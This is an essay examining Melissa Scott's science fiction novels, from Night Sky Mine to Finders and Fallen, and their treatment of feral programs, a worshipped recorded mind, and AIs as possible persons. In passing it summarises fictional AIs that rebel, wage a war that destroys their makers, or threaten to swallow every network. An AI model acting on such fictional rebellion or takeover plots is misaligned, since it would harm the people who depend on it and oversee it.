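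In *Night Sky Mine*, Kelly 2/1 Ista, an apprentice hypothecary, is a foundling, the only survivor of a disaster on a mining platform. When the crew of another mine vanishes, she joins two investigators. According to the Kirkus review, they discover that conspirators inside the mining company are using captured mines to breed feral programs. The conspirators may also have accidentally produced a "demogorgon", a precursor of AI that can swallow every network it reaches and that all hypothecaries dread.

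StoryBundle's *Night Sky Mine* page reprints a scene in which Ista and her teacher, Trindade, trap a spiny program called a vetch for a customer. A mandaleon, one of the top predators, then drifts into view. Ista holds her breath as if it could hear her, though she is watching it on a display in a shop. Trindade likes to see big predators because they are a sign of a healthy network, but the company fears contamination, and she'll report this one to keep her licence. Their disagreement could be about wolves near a sheep farm, and neither Ista nor Trindade wonders whether the mandaleon is a person.

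### Metaphors for technology

In 2019 Thornton asked Scott what our relationship with nature and mythology reveals about our relationship with the internet. Scott began with her doctoral research on muskets, then turned to the metaphors people use for computing. She said that almost from the beginning people imagined the internet as a place, though it might have been equally useful to compare it to a text, a conversation or a symphony. They also described programming as magic. A good programmer was a wizard, a program could be a "daemon," and the leaders of the industry were gods and demigods.

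Scott thought the magical language captured what using the internet is like, since most people click on words and get results without knowing how. But she thought it also shaped their attitudes. To her, people who say they don't understand smartphones or Facebook sound as if they are refusing to understand magic, something "not meant for mere mortals." She doubted that the major players in big technology companies "would have the same social power" if the public didn't see them as sorcerers.

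She gave no evidence for this, and the companies have more obvious sources of power. Someone who thinks Facebook is easy to understand may still be stuck on it because all their friends are there. Her point is more convincing about trust, since people who believe they can't understand a technology are badly placed to question what its makers tell them about it.

Scott said *Night Sky Mine* was a way of "imagining new metaphors" and following their consequences, in this case by making programs complex enough to behave like living organisms. The comparison is useful to Trindade, who can recognise a vetch's bite in a damaged reef of code. But it also brings in assumptions. A predator's place in the ecosystem is a decent reason to spare a wolf, but less clearly a reason to spare a program on a mining company's computers. Scott said *Trouble and Her Friends* did something similar with the idea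 of the internet as the Wild West.

She didn't apply any of this to the constructs on Persephone. "Person" could be one more metaphor that helps people deal with a strange machine, even if it isn't true. But Dreampeace needs it to be literally true, since nobody would free Manfred just because thinking of it as a person made it easier to fly with.

### The Shapes of Their Hearts

*The Shapes of Their Hearts* (1998) is about a machine that people worship. The Kirkus review describes a blockaded planet, Eden, whose fanatical inhabitants, the Children, have an AI called the Memoriant that contains the recorded mind of their prophet, Gabril Aurik. An exported copy helped terrorists bomb another planet, Jericho, and a rich survivor of the attack hires Anton Tso, a clone who trades on Eden, to steal a copy that can break through computer security. The novel's page on Scott's website, which calls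 the planet Idun, describes Tso's task as stopping the terrorism "without killing God."

Aurik loathed human cloning and the faster-than-light drive, which warps DNA. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Shapes of Their Hearts*, his objection to the drive keeps his followers on their planet, so they smuggle out copies of the Memoriant to spread the faith. They rely on these copies of a mind even though they detest cloned bodies.

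Scott told Locus in January 1999 that the novel "took an abrupt right turn halfway through" and became a much different book, which she thought was better. Her characters don't normally change so drastically while she is writing. The new direction was philosophical and religious, and it brought in biological robots as well as AI. "Where do you draw the line on a human being?" she asked.

She didn't answer the question or explain what she meant by biological robots. The idea is as old as the word "robot," which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, where a factory makes workers out of artificial flesh. She may not have had Tso in mind, since a clone is a human being who shares someone else's genes.

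Scott turned next to religion, and said more about the believers than about the mind they believed in. She wanted to know how a traditional faith would "adapt, cope, mutate," and what it would do to believers who had chosen it or been born into it.

The Memoriant raises a different question from Manfred. Aurik was a man, so there was a mind to record, but it is unclear whether the recording is still Aurik and, if it is, whether every copy is too. Erasing the copy behind the bombing might kill someone, or it might only destroy a likeness. Worship also gives the Memoriant a standing that Dreampeace never sought for constructs, though people who believe a program is God are unlikely to think about its civil rights.

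### The Jazz

Scott was already writing *The Jazz* (2000) when she talked to Locus. Its premise was that everything on the internet is "jazz," meaning lies, stories and jokes that people make up for fun and the unhip take seriously. Her example was a claim that Schoenberg's twelve-tone music had been a Nazi spy tool. As she described the plot, a sixteen-year-old steals a program that can read a piece of jazz and determine "what the writer's intent really was." The program belongs to a film company, which wants it because it can also predict whether a film will be a hit.

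When the novel appeared nearly a year and a half later, reviewers described a program that rewrites rather than reads. Kirkus Reviews' *The Jazz* calls the program Orpha-Toto and says it edits mediocre works into winners. Elisabeth Carey's review, *The Jazz*, says it tells the young thief, known online as Keyz, how to fix his rather pedestrian creation, which then becomes a runaway hit. Scott may have changed the program as she wrote, or the reviewers may have mentioned only one of its abilities. A program that could tell what a writer was trying to do, and what an audience would like, could plausibly both read and rewrite.

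This program is stolen property, and Scott did not describe it as a possible person. Her website summarises *The Jazz* as a road chase in which a jazz artist called Tin Lizzy helps the boy escape from the police and a vengeful studio head.

Thornton asked Scott in 2019 how cyberpunk had changed between the 1990s and the 2000s. Scott said that by the time she wrote *The Jazz* everybody was using the web, so being online no longer took special skill, and her characters manipulated information instead of code. Her "one regret" was that she hadn't pushed this nearly far enough. She had thought of manipulating information as "far more benign" than false news later proved to be.

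Scott had often said that science fiction is mainly about the present, but here she judged one of her novels by what happened after it came out. Her regret was about people who spread lies, and she didn't mention the program. Earlier in the interview, she had also declined to blame the troubles of online communities entirely on governments and corporations, pointing to "the social norms that we've allowed to evolve" there.

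### The AI War

*Finders* (2018) and *Fallen* (2023) take place long after a war with AIs destroyed the advanced civilization of a people later called the Ancestors. Scott planned three novels and told Lundoff, on catherineldf, that she was writing them in reverse chronological order. In *Finders*, salvagers live off the Ancestors' wreckage. *Fallen* goes back to the Successors, who came between the Ancestors and the salvagers, and the third book, *Firstborn*, was to cover the war.

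Other people describe the AIs bluntly. Library Journal's review of *Finders* describes a war against "evil AIs," and the publisher's summary on StoryBundle's *Fallen* page calls them "malevolent." Lundoff, who selected the book for StoryBundle, used "rogue AI" in her note there. Athena Andreadis, the series' editor, is more neutral. Her note on StoryBundle's *Finders* page mentions Scott's "sophisticated examinations of sentient AIs."

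Scott's own words in the two interviews are milder still. She mentions "the trapped AI" and "the AI who were left" at the end of *Finders*, but doesn't call them evil. The harshest passage in her answers is a plot summary of *Finders*, which she gave both interviewers and which matches the publisher's blurb word for word. In it, the Ancestors created a "power" that almost destroyed them, and the heroine, Cassilde Sam, has visions in which this power whispers "its own version of what happened."

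There is more than one version of the Ancestors' story. Scott told Lundoff that the people in *Finders* know it as a myth, and that her short story "Firstborn, Lastborn" (2016) was the "real" one behind it. A year later she told Thornton that the planned novel would be about "Anketil and Irtholin, the Dedalor, and their treachery," which set off the AI War. It's unclear whether the traitors are the two women, Anketil and Irtholin, or the Dedalor, whom she didn't explain. But she had distinguished the women from the AI when talking to Lundoff, so she apparently wasn't blaming the AI for starting the war.

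Kelly Jennings's review in Strange Horizons gives the fullest account of the short story. The First-born, who settled space first, own almost everything. Later settlers own little, and so do the "facendi," people built to do the dangerous work of making planets habitable. The First-born also control, and partly own, the powerful AIs that run their civilization. Anketil, one of the First-born, learns that someone has found Gold Shining Bone, a rebel AI stranded outside time and space to prevent a war. She could rescue it and the crew of the ship it controlled, but that might start the war.

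This differs considerably from Lundoff's summary, in which AIs at war use humans as pawns. In Jennings's account, the war hasn't begun, and humans have a claim of ownership over the AIs. The narrator belongs to none of the three classes and is "something entirely other," which readers don't understand until the end. Jennings doesn't say what that is. The obvious guess is a machine, but Scott's website doesn't confirm it. Its page for *To Shape the Dark*, the anthology that contains the story, mentions only "a scientist and her lover."

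### Hostile AIs and possible persons

A scene from *Fallen* on StoryBundle's page shows a freighter captain, Nic, bargaining with one of the surviving AIs. The AIs are now trapped in "the possible," which starships have to cross. Publishers Weekly's *Fallen* (2023) describes it as an alternate dimension. Nic uses a forbidden device to ask an AI called Beast for protection during the crossing. She offers it three hundred grams of material, then four hundred. Beast laughs and demands to "taste" her passenger, Rejane, who is willing. They agree on terms "as we have bargained before."

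Beast is dangerous, and Nic fears that it could betray her to the other AIs, but "malevolent" is too simple a word for a machine that sells humans protection from its own kind. Beast is curious, vain and good at haggling, and Nic treats it as a person. A sceptic could say of Beast what Lyardin said of Manfred, but Nic needs to know whether Beast will keep its word and doesn't stop to consider whether it really is a person.

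The main difference from the Persephone novels is that Nic has no legal power over Beast. People in those novels hold such power over a machine while they argue over whether it is a person. Nic has to give Beast something it wants, and no court could improve her position.

Manfred badly injures Jian in a 1992 novel, the demogorgon appeared the year before Celeste, and the Memoriant's bombing came the year after Celeste, so Scott did not simply turn from sympathetic machines to dangerous ones as she got older. A hostile machine could also still be a person, just as human enemies are. If the First-born's AIs were conscious, their owners were keeping people as property, and the rebellion may have been partly a slave revolt, though Scott hasn't called it one.

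Scott also continued to write about workers. The notstatschat blogger thought the Persephone novels compared the status of a program with that of "a racial underclass," and the short story has both owned AIs and an underclass built for labour. In 1997, Publishers Weekly credited Scott with a better understanding of how new technology affects working-class people than Isaac Asimov showed in his early robot stories. She told Lundoff that *Finders*, like her other work, is about "working people with jobs and lives" who take up a cause larger than their own affairs.

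Scott isn't known to have explained why the AIs in her later books are so different from Manfred and Celeste. Thornton asked about both sets of novels in one interview, but didn't compare them. The nearest thing to an explanation is her comment to him that space opera is "perfect for looking at the aftermath of technological innovation." By the time of *Finders*, any argument about the rights of the Ancestors' AIs is long past, and people have to live with the results. That would account for much of the difference, though she was talking about genres, not her AIs.

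Scott was working on *Fallen* around 2021, when she told the Odyssey Writing Workshop that the singularity did not appeal to her as a storyteller. That fits the two published novels, which begin after what the critic James Nicoll, in *Reviews by Contributor*, calls "nigh-godlike AIs" have brought down their makers. *Firstborn*, which would show the AIs at their height, was at the "extremely sprawling plot" stage in 2019, and Scott's most recent solo novel, *Point of Hearts* (2025), is a fantasy. No public comment by her since 2022 on chatbots, generative AI or the risks of AI has come to light.
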